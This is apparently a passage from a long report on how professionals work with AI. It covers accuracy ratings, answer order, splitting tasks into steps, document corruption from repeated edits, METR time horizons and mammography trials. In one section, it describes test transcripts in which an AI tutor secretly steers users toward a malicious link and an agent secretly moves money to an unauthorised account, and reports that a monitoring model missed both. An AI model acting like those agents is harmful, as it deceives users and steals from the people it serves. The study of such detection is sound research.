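Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, which gives a red light. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 76% average 92%, which gives an orange light. Averaging can therefore hide one model's very low rating.

Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher (interval 1.4 to 13.9). If all of that gain came from the three cases with planted errors, they gained about 15 points on each of those cases. The same calculation for the earlier trial gives a loss of about 28 points from a flawed recommendation, so the ratings may have prevented roughly half of the loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The interval also includes benefits too small to matter.

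The trial always showed the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it's unclear which of them helped. The accuracy figure is the same for all six patients, so it can't show which recommendations are wrong, but it might make physicians more careful overall. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), clinicians who saw an AI's performance figures reported slightly less trust in it than in a standard scoring rule for sore throats.

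The traffic light is the more plausible cause of the gain because it differs from case to case. A four-group trial could test this by showing physicians the accuracy figure, the light, both or neither. A fifth group with randomly coloured lights would show whether an unfamiliar warning is enough to make physicians read more carefully.

Ratings are also likely to work less well in a hospital than in the trial, because wrong recommendations are rarer there. Suppose a red light appears on 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the light flags 400 wrong and 50 right recommendations, so 89% of red lights are justified. If only 5% are wrong, it flags 40 wrong and 95 right recommendations, so 30% of red lights are justified. Physicians who find that most red lights are false alarms may start to ignore them.

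### When does a second model help?

A second model can expose an error only if it does not make the same error. If two models answer the same 1,000 questions, each gets 100 wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, the second model will be wrong on about 10 of the first model's 100 errors. A system that flags every disagreement will flag the other 90, along with about 90 questions that only the second model got wrong. Where the models agree, at most 10 of about 820 answers are wrong, or 1.2%.

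If the models share 60 of their errors and give the same wrong answer each time, the system flags only 40 of the first model's 100 errors. The models agree on 920 answers, of which 60 (6.5%) are wrong. Agreement is still evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than a user might assume from two models that are each 90% accurate. If they share all 100 errors, they never disagree, so the second model catches none of them.

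People planted the errors in the trial, so the three rating models were judging mistakes that none of them had made, which is probably easier than judging their own. Two of the models came from companies other than OpenAI, which makes them less likely to share ChatGPT's errors. They could still share some, because developers train their models on much of the same text. GPT-5.1 would be the least useful of the three for catching its own errors. A trial with errors that ChatGPT had actually made would be a harder and more realistic test.

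### Who should answer first?

A doctor who examines a patient before seeing the AI's diagnosis can form an opinion that the AI has not influenced. But people are reluctant to change an answer once they have given it.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found both effects in 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's findings with the X-ray, while others had to record their own first and could then revise them. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their findings. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Seeing the AI's findings at the start made little difference for life-threatening conditions.

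The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its findings at the start did only marginally better because they also followed its errors.

Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with lay people, which gave mixed results. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice if they answered before seeing it. Green and Chen found that answering first brought a marginal gain in accuracy, and another experiment found no difference. In the mammography study, the order hardly mattered. Radiologists followed 36% of the altered ratings when they saw them before giving their own, and 34% when they saw them afterwards. The 34% counts only cases in which the radiologist's own rating had been right, while the 36% may include errors that the radiologists would have made anyway, so answering first may have protected them even less than the figures suggest.

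Whether answering first improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. The invented professional from the first section accepts 95% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. Suppose answering first lowers these shares to 80% and 30%. With the AI from that section, which is right in 90% of cases, joint accuracy then falls from about 92% to 89.5%. With an AI that is right in 60% of cases, it rises from 73% to 76%. The two orders are equally accurate when the AI is right in about 76% of cases.

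### The trial of first and second opinions

Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders using a language model in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026, *npj Digital Medicine*). They gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues had used. The AI was GPT-4, instructed to analyse each case independently and then draw up a table of its own and the physician's proposed diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each.

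In the first-opinion group, 27 physicians read GPT-4's analysis before giving their own. In the second-opinion group, 43 physicians wrote their answers using ordinary reference works, pasted them into the chat along with the case, and decided whether to revise them.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

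The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). Seeing the AI's answer early seems to make people follow it more, which would raise scores when the AI is more accurate than the physicians.

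The score without AI comes from the second-opinion group's first answers. These physicians knew they would get help and a chance to revise, so they may have put less effort into their first attempt, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI.

After seeing GPT-4's opinion, the second-opinion group improved its final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%. The score rose from zero to full marks in eight cases. Where the answers got worse, the score fell by one point out of four in all but one case. A third of this group asked GPT-4 nothing further after reading its analysis, but all of them still changed something in their answers. In the first-opinion group, 11% asked nothing further.

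The second-opinion arrangement also failed to keep GPT-4's analysis independent of the physician's answers. GPT-4 was supposed to analyse the case before considering those answers, but it had already received them. In a sample of 29 such cases, its analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with only 3% in matched cases where it had not seen the physician's answers. A physician who was wrong could therefore get apparently independent support for the mistake. The remedy is to have the AI finish its analysis without the physician's answers, and to hide that analysis until the physician has answered.

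Answering first added little time. Physicians in the second-opinion group took 688 seconds per case on average, 57 seconds longer than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds, about 15%, and statistically significant. The veterinary radiologists took no longer when they answered first. Other methods that Fogliato and colleagues describe, such as making people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it, reduced reliance and improved results but took more time.

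Users' opinions of the tool differed more between the studies. The veterinary radiologists found the AI less useful when they had to answer first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 98% of the second-opinion group and 96% of the first-opinion group enjoyed working with the AI, and about 95% of each would use it in their daily work. These physicians volunteered for a study of AI, so they probably liked such tools more than most physicians do. The table of agreements and disagreements may also have made answering first seem less like wasted work.

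Neither study deliberately introduced errors, and GPT-4 did well on the cases in the trial, so the physicians' scores are little help in judging which order is safer when the AI is badly wrong. Even when answering first does not improve accuracy, it gives a hospital the record of first answers it needs to count negative consultations.

### Showing people where to look

The aids that worked gave professionals something specific to examine. A heatmap directed radiologists to part of a mammogram, a red light directed physicians to one recommendation, and GPT-4's table showed them the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. General warnings have a poorer record. BCG consultants followed GPT-4's wrong output even after a warning, and the junior solicitor in Cork v Smith was repeatedly advised to check the rule but sent the letter anyway. None of these studies directly compared a warning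 with a more specific aid, so we still need to test whether specificity explains the difference.

Marking one area of an image can also draw attention away from others. In one breast-screening study, for example, readers using AI missed more of the cancers it had not marked. Marks also take time to inspect. AuntMinnie reports that readers in that study spent nine seconds longer on a mammogram with four or more marks than on one with none.

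An aid that shows only the evidence for an answer can therefore make matters worse. The doctor with the chest-pain patient already has three true reasons to send him home. A note that he has had only one blood test is more useful to her than a reminder that AI can make mistakes, because she can act on it.

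## Does breaking work into small steps make AI more reliable?

Breaking work into small steps makes AI more reliable if people or software can check or repeat each step before the next one builds on it. Otherwise, a long series of small steps can fail as often as one long task, because an error at any point can spoil the result.

### How errors compound

Suppose a job has *s* steps, all of them must be right, and an AI gets each one right with probability *p*, whatever happened on the others. The chance that the whole job is right is then

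*p*^*s*

An AI that is right on 99% of steps completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time. It completes 1,000 steps without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete 100 steps without an error nine times out of ten, it would have to be right on 99.9% of steps.

Grouping the steps into stages doesn't change the overall success rate. If an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time does 100 steps as ten stages of ten, it gets each stage right 90.4% of the time and all ten stages right 37% of the time, the same as without the grouping.

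Splitting work into steps helps because it creates places to catch errors. Suppose a job has 100 steps and the AI gets 1% of steps wrong. A check after every step catches 90% of errors and raises no false alarms, and the AI redoes any step that fails. About one step in 1,000 then stays wrong, and all 100 steps are right about 90% of the time. The AI redoes only about one step per job. A single check at the end that catches 90% of faulty jobs does nearly as well, at 85%, but the AI has to do the whole job 2.3 times on average. With 1,000 steps, checking each one gives a 36% chance of a perfect result. Checking only at the end gives almost no chance, because nearly every attempt contains an error, so most jobs that pass contain errors the check missed.

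The formula underestimates reliability for a lot of professional work. A typing error in a contract may do no harm, and a later step sometimes exposes an earlier mistake. The formula can also overestimate reliability, because one mistake may make the next more likely.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took splitting and repetition to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solves Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves, and the researchers counted a single wrong move as failure. In earlier tests, leading models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

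MAKER makes a separate call to a language model for each move. The call contains a general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which goes into the next call. Each call leaves out the rest of the history, so a long record of earlier moves can't interfere with the model's answer.

A program discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format and requests a new one. It doesn't repair the discarded replies, because early experiments suggested that they often came from muddled reasoning. Replies longer than about 700 tokens (words or parts of words) were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with around 0.1% for shorter ones.

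The program then treats each remaining reply as a vote and repeats the question until one answer leads every other by *k* votes. If *k* is 3, three identical replies settle the move. If the first three replies split two to one, the leading answer wins four to one if it gets the next two votes.

Suppose the model is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

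*p*^*k* ÷ (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

Voting improves on a single reply only if *p* is above one half. For a model that is right 99% of the time, the formula gives these results.

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a step ends up wrong | Chance that a million steps are all right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero | 2.0 |
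| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising *k* from 3 to 4 adds about one vote per step and changes the likely outcome from failure to near-certain success. The required lead grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting on large pieces of work would take far more computation. A model that is right on 99% of moves would produce a correct sequence of 1,000 moves about once in 23,000 attempts, so getting two correct sequences that match would take about 46,000 attempts on average.

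For the full puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. With *k* set to 3, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. At that error rate, the formula gives a 99.9% chance of success with *k* = 3 and only 35% with *k* = 2. The first few votes settled almost every move, though one move took 18 rounds.

A short conventional program can solve Towers of Hanoi perfectly, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose the puzzle to test how long a model can follow instructions without a slip, and they gave the model the strategy. The run is strong evidence that repetition can remove occasional slips, but it does not show that a model can work out the steps itself.

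### Would this work for legal or clinical tasks?

Towers of Hanoi suits MAKER unusually well because the steps are known in advance, a program can compare two answers exactly, and the model's errors were nearly independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it got no move wrong both times. Legal and clinical work often lacks all of these advantages.

A lawyer researching whether a court can release a liquidator does not know at the start which provisions matter, and each search depends on what the last one found. If the plan leaves out a necessary search, voting on the other steps will not reveal the gap. Meyerson and colleagues also had models vote on how to split up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising early results, but multiplication has fixed rules, unlike diagnosis or legal argument.

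Comparing answers is also harder. Two accurate summaries of a witness statement will use different words, so a program that looks for identical text would count them as different. The researchers suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing. But that model might overlook a missing condition, such as the warning to staff in the earlier email example, and count a wrong answer as a vote for the right one.

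Shared errors are a more serious problem because voting makes a wrong answer more likely to win when the model gives it more often than the right one. Suppose a model answers a legal question correctly 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes lowers the chance of a right answer to 23%, and requiring a lead of ten lowers it to under 2%. The votes would also mostly agree, which could falsely reassure the user. Even in the puzzle, when the program tried to repair badly formatted replies and kept long ones, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than would be expected if their errors were independent.

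Models do repeat their failures on longer tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task and voting on the answers could help with the mixed third, but on the tasks GPT-5 always failed, there would be no correct answer to choose.

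Splitting can also remove information that a later step needs. In the puzzle, the next move depends only on the position of the disks and the previous move. But suppose one call summarises a patient's blood tests, which show poor kidney function, and another recommends a painkiller based only on a description of the pain. Without the kidney result, the model may recommend ibuprofen, which can damage the kidneys further. Each answer is reasonable given its input, so repeating the calls would not expose the mistake. Sending the whole record with every call would avoid the mistake, but would bring back the long inputs that splitting was supposed to remove.

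Some professional tasks resemble the puzzle. When a firm extracts the date and total from each of 5,000 invoices, for example, it knows the steps in advance and can compare the answers exactly. But the model could still misread a smudged digit every time.

### Leaving the determinate parts to ordinary software

A conventional program can often handle a step that has one right answer and a known way to find it. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, proposes giving every such step to software and only the rest to the AI model. Gowda tested this on 88 cases in a program for editing 3D scenes, using nine models ranging from a very small one that runs on a local computer to Claude Fable 5.1.

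A request such as "move the left wheel up by two units" requires the system to find the object, choose the operation and extract the distance. In the first version, the model did all three. In the second, software identified the objects and the operation wherever the wording was unambiguous, and split requests with several operations. The model still extracted the values, resolved ambiguous wording and named unlabelled objects.

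| Share of cases correct | Smallest model alone | Smallest model with software | Fable 5.1 alone | Fable 5.1 with software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the objects | 5% | 91% | 68% | 91% |
| Choosing the operation | 9% | 86% | 100% | 86% |
| Extracting the values | 68% | 86% | 95% | 91% |
| Handling several operations | 0% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Naming unlabelled objects | 67% | 67% | 100% | 100% |
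| Overall | 27% | 85% | 89% | 90% |

Dividing the work greatly improved the smallest model's results but made almost no difference to the strongest model's. On its own, Fable 5.1 chose the right operation in all 22 cases. With the software it got three wrong, apparently because it had to accept the software's choice. All nine models scored 86% on this part when they used the software. Because the software applies its rules consistently, a faulty rule produces the same error every time, but a programmer who finds it can correct it once for every model.

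This is a test of one system by the person who proposed the method, so it is weak evidence about other fields. The method also needs material in which every item has a name and software can list all the items. An accounting ledger already has this structure, but for a photograph somebody would have to create and maintain the labels.

Professionals could still use the same division for parts of their work. The model can read the facts from a letter, and software can use them to calculate a filing deadline, the interest on a debt or a drug dose based on a patient's weight. The remaining risk is that the model misreads a fact. If it reads 86 kg as 68 kg, the software will calculate the wrong dose even though its arithmetic is correct, so somebody needs to check the weight against the record.

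### What happens when a model edits a document repeatedly?

Professionals often give a model a document and ask for one change after another. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) of Microsoft Research simulated this without any professionals taking part, using 19 models and real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

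To score thousands of edits without writing out the correct result of each one, the researchers paired every edit with its reverse. For example, a model first had to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and then, in a new session, merge the files back into one ledger in date order. If it made no mistakes, the merged ledger would match the original. A program written for each field compared the two versions by content, so 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter counted as equal. Each document went through ten such pairs, or 20 edits.

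| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 10 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |

These three leading models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Results varied greatly between fields. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro met the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields.

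Although the averages change smoothly, about 80% of the damage comes from drops of at least 10 points in a single pair of edits. A document can survive several edits intact and then lose much of its content in the next. Good early results also don't reliably predict later ones. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20 they scored 48% and 64%, respectively.

In weaker models, most of the damage came from missing content. Stronger models mostly altered content instead, which is harder to notice. A cook skimming a recipe's ingredients would notice that the butter was missing, but may not notice that the recipe lists 800 g of it instead of 200 g.

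Each edit in this experiment had its own instruction and its own session, so the work was already split into small steps. Damage built up because each edit started from the document the previous one had left, and nobody checked it in between. This is strong evidence against relying only on splitting work into small steps.

Other results from the same experiment do favour smaller pieces. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on documents of about 10,000. When the researchers removed related but unnecessary documents from its input, its score rose from 71.5% to 77.8%. Limiting what a model sees seems to help as long as it still gets everything it needs. Four GPT models scored about 6 points lower on average when they had tools to run code or change files directly, though Laban and colleagues used a basic setup and expect that a better one might give better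 results.

The test is harsher than ordinary office work, because few people would ask for 20 major restructurings without looking at the document, and because the score also counts mistakes made while undoing an edit. Models have also improved quickly, from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, with 16 months between the versions tested. The newest models tested date from March 2026, so current ones probably do less damage.

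Professionals could adapt the method as a check. After a model splits a ledger into files by category, a separate session could merge the files, and software could compare the result with the original. Any difference would show that the split or the merge had gone wrong. The check would not work for a summary, which nobody can turn back into the full document. It would also miss an expense put in the wrong category, because merging the files would put it back in its correct place by date.

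### How long a task can leading models finish alone?

If models could reliably finish a day's work unaided, professionals would have less reason to split it. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete. It gives them more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then estimates each agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (the 50% horizon) or four times out of five (the 80% horizon). Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and agents usually finish much faster.

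In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview, an early-2026 model, has an 80% horizon of four hours. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

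The exact horizons are uncertain. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake and cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would barely change their rate of growth. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

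A success rate of 50%, or even 80%, is too low for most work that a professional would sign without checking. If errors occurred at a constant rate per hour of human work, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. This is a rough illustration, because METR does not assume a constant rate. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

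AI companies' own records suggest that models finish less everyday work than the chart implies. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed its research tasks without human help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depends on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates of 79% for monitoring the training of a model and 25% for writing the software that runs models for users. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents could do even some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

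Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. These figures are far below METR's four hours partly because METR times people who are new to the task. An insider might be up to ten times faster, which would cut four hours to as little as 24 minutes. But OpenAI's figures include newer models, which should do better, so the difference in timing probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

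METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a computer can score, while real work often has neither. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### Have stronger models reduced the need for small steps?

Stronger models can handle larger pieces of work. An AI that is right on 99% of steps has a 90% chance of completing about 10 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 105. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore lets a professional make each piece about ten times longer. The experiments are consistent with this, since Fable 5.1 gained almost nothing from Gowda's division of work and newer GPT models preserved far more of each document than older ones.

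The need for checks has fallen much less. OpenAI's agents still fail on about two thirds of the company's four-to-eight-hour tasks when they work alone. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. None of these studies tested one strong model on the same professional job both whole and in pieces, with equal checking, so the best step size for current models remains unknown.

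For a strong model, it makes sense to divide the work where the output can be checked against something, even if that leaves some pieces large. Suppose an accountant asks a model to import a year of transactions, build a forecast and write a memo about it. The accountant can compare the imported totals with the ledger before the forecast begins, and have the model redo only the import if they differ. Splitting the memo into one call per sentence would add many calls without giving the accountant anything new to check it against.

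## Does giving AI only part of a job improve the result?

Giving AI only part of a job can improve the result, but this depends heavily on which part. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with far less reading when an AI's risk score determined which mammograms got a second reader. In a test with lay people, splitting hard questions between people and AI produced fewer right answers than the AI gave alone. The 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues linked dividing the work to better results but could not show that the division caused them.

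### Sending uncertain cases to people

A simple way to divide work is to use the AI's answer when its confidence is high and a person's answer when it is low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,886 questions from nine existing sets. Some required a web search, expert knowledge or reading a long text. Others were puzzles or involved transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. They also collected answers from 420 people recruited online, who were not professionals in the subjects.

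The researchers left out one set of factual questions because the AI got almost all of them right. They used part of the rest to choose the confidence thresholds and tested those thresholds on the remaining 952. The AI alone was right on 68.9% of these, and the majority answer among people was right on 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two was right on 69.3%. That gain of 0.4 points over the AI alone is about four questions, which could easily be chance.

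People could have helped on only the 8.9% of questions that they got right and the AI got wrong, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78% accuracy. Most of this possible gain was lost because the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. On the deception transcripts, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

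The kind of question may be a better guide than confidence when deciding which cases to give to AI. In one set of transcripts, people noticed when an assistant used social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI detected technical threats such as suspicious links. A firm could send each kind of case to whichever is better at it, but the researchers found this pattern by looking back at their results and have not tested it on new cases.

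In another test, participants got more help with the questions on which the AI was least confident. Before answering, they saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. They improved by 17.4 points when the AI's own answer was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they adopted its suggestion 61% of the time. Some also chose the first suggestion when the second was right.

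### Splitting each question into parts

Xu and colleagues then tried dividing the work within each question. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts on average, answered each part, and rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 1. People had to answer the parts rated below 0.8, about a fifth of the total, and could correct the others. GPT-5-mini then combined the answers into a final one.

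The table shows how many questions each method got right. It covers only 122 test questions, all chosen because the AI was unsure of them. Where several people answered a question, the table uses the majority answer.

| Type of question | Number | People alone | AI alone | People shown two AI answers | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 20 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Long reading | 16 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
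| Very hard exam questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Expert-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **43** | **46** | **47** | **36** |

Splitting the work raised accuracy by 10 points on web search, 25 on long reading and 18 on the very hard exam questions, compared with people working alone. These gains come from two, four and two questions respectively, so they are weak evidence.

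The web-search result is the most promising, because splitting the work between people and AI produced better results than either did alone. A typical question was to name a politician who joined a BBC council in the same year as two other events. Each fact needed a separate search, and the AI passed almost half of the parts to people, who could look them up one at a time.

The gain on long reading has a different cause. The AI was confident about nearly everything and passed only 0.5% of the parts to people. It also got 10 of the 16 questions right without splitting. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting helped by focusing attention on the relevant passages, but a simpler explanation is that the AI did nearly all the work and was better at it than people.

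Splitting did worst on deception, where every answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The question was whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, but GPT-5-mini split it into ten parts about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away, and none of the parts addressed this. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 parts about things like spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all confidently and sent none to people.

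The method failed on the science questions partly because answering them required weighing several pieces of expert knowledge together. On some, the AI rated every part at 0.9 or higher, asked for no help, and still reached a wrong answer. On logic puzzles, it sometimes translated each clue correctly but left solving the puzzle off its list of parts.

This method lets the AI decide how to divide the job and which parts need a person. As with voting over small steps, if the plan leaves out the important part, the result will be wrong even if people correctly answer everything they receive. A lawyer dividing up a contract review would know to ask whether the contract serves the client, so the method might work better if a professional planned the parts, though the study did not test this.

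### A limited role in breast screening

The AI's role in the Swedish mammography trial was set in advance. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. According to Lund University, the AI sorted mammograms for single or double reading and marked suspicious findings.

The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, the developer set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), a review of 13 screening studies, describes what happened next.

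| Risk score | Approximate share of examinations | Radiologists reading | AI marks shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 70% | One | No |
| 8 or 9 | 20% | One | Yes |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Yes |

At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests. The AI still had some influence over that decision, because the rule was to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the radiologist saw an obvious false alarm.

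*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the main results. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, a statistically significant difference. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come from recalling more healthy women.

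The researchers counted a cancer as missed if it was found between screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 missed cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial's main aim was to show that AI support would not increase missed cancers by more than 20%, and it met that aim.

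Screening with AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers may therefore have been slow-growing ones that would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding them early could save lives, or it could lead to treatment that some women did not need. The trial has not followed women for long enough to tell.

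The reduction in work is much clearer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, from interim results published in 2023. The design implies a similar cut. If one examination in ten gets two readers and the rest get one, 100 examinations need 110 readings instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

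The trial tested sorting and marking together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also tested only one arrangement, so we don't know whether the same AI would have done better with a larger or smaller role.

### The same AI in different roles

Another Swedish study, by Dembrower and colleagues in 2023, comes closer to comparing a narrow role for AI with a broad one. It used one AI system on 55,581 screening examinations and compared several ways of combining the system's readings with radiologists' readings. Sossavi and colleagues report the results.

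| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found per 1,000 | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 29.3 |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 15.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4.70 | 28.0 |
| AI and two radiologists | 4.84 | 31.0 |

The AI and radiologists together found slightly more cancers than the AI alone, but they also recalled far more women. For every 1,000 women screened, adding one radiologist found 0.27 more cancers and led to 12.5 more recalls, or about 46 extra recalls for each extra cancer. Many screening services would accept this trade, since a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall.

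de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, compared 17 possible roles for one AI system among 10,889 women in Aberdeen. All the women had standard double reading. If the AI recommended recalling a woman whom the radiologists had cleared, human readers looked at her mammogram again. The researchers also used the AI's results to simulate what would have happened if it had replaced the second reader in some cases. The table shows four of the roles, each compared with standard double reading.

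| Role of the AI | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra check after double reading (used live) | 10.4% more | 11.3% more | 6% more |
| Second reader when it and the first reader both clear the woman (simulated) | Same | 12.2% fewer | 37% fewer |
| Second reader whenever it agrees with the first (simulated) | One fewer | 5.8% fewer | 44% fewer |
| Extra check, plus second reader when both clear the woman (partly simulated) | 10.4% more | 0.8% fewer | Up to 31% fewer |

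Using the AI as an extra check found 11 cancers that two radiologists had missed or dismissed, but it added work. Using the AI as a second reader saved work but found no additional cancers. Combining the two roles gave most of both benefits. The AI used different thresholds for some roles, so the role does not explain all the differences.

The simulations assume that radiologists would read the same way if the AI replaced a colleague in practice, which is doubtful. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers using AI found fewer of the cancers that the AI had missed, and a radiologist who knows that no colleague will read the mammogram might become more careful or more hurried. None of the 17 roles let the AI decide alone, so the study shows which limited roles worked best, but not whether a limited role beats a broad one.

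Some evidence from outside medicine comes from *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players, who were not professionals using AI at work. Each team had two AI teammates that could answer some questions without permission. Teams could remove this right for the rest of a game and still see the AI's suggestions on other questions. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by restricting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them free throughout. The ninth, a strong team, restricted its AI too much. Teams usually restricted an AI after seeing it make mistakes, so the result supports narrowing the role of an unreliable AI more than narrowing every AI's role from the start.

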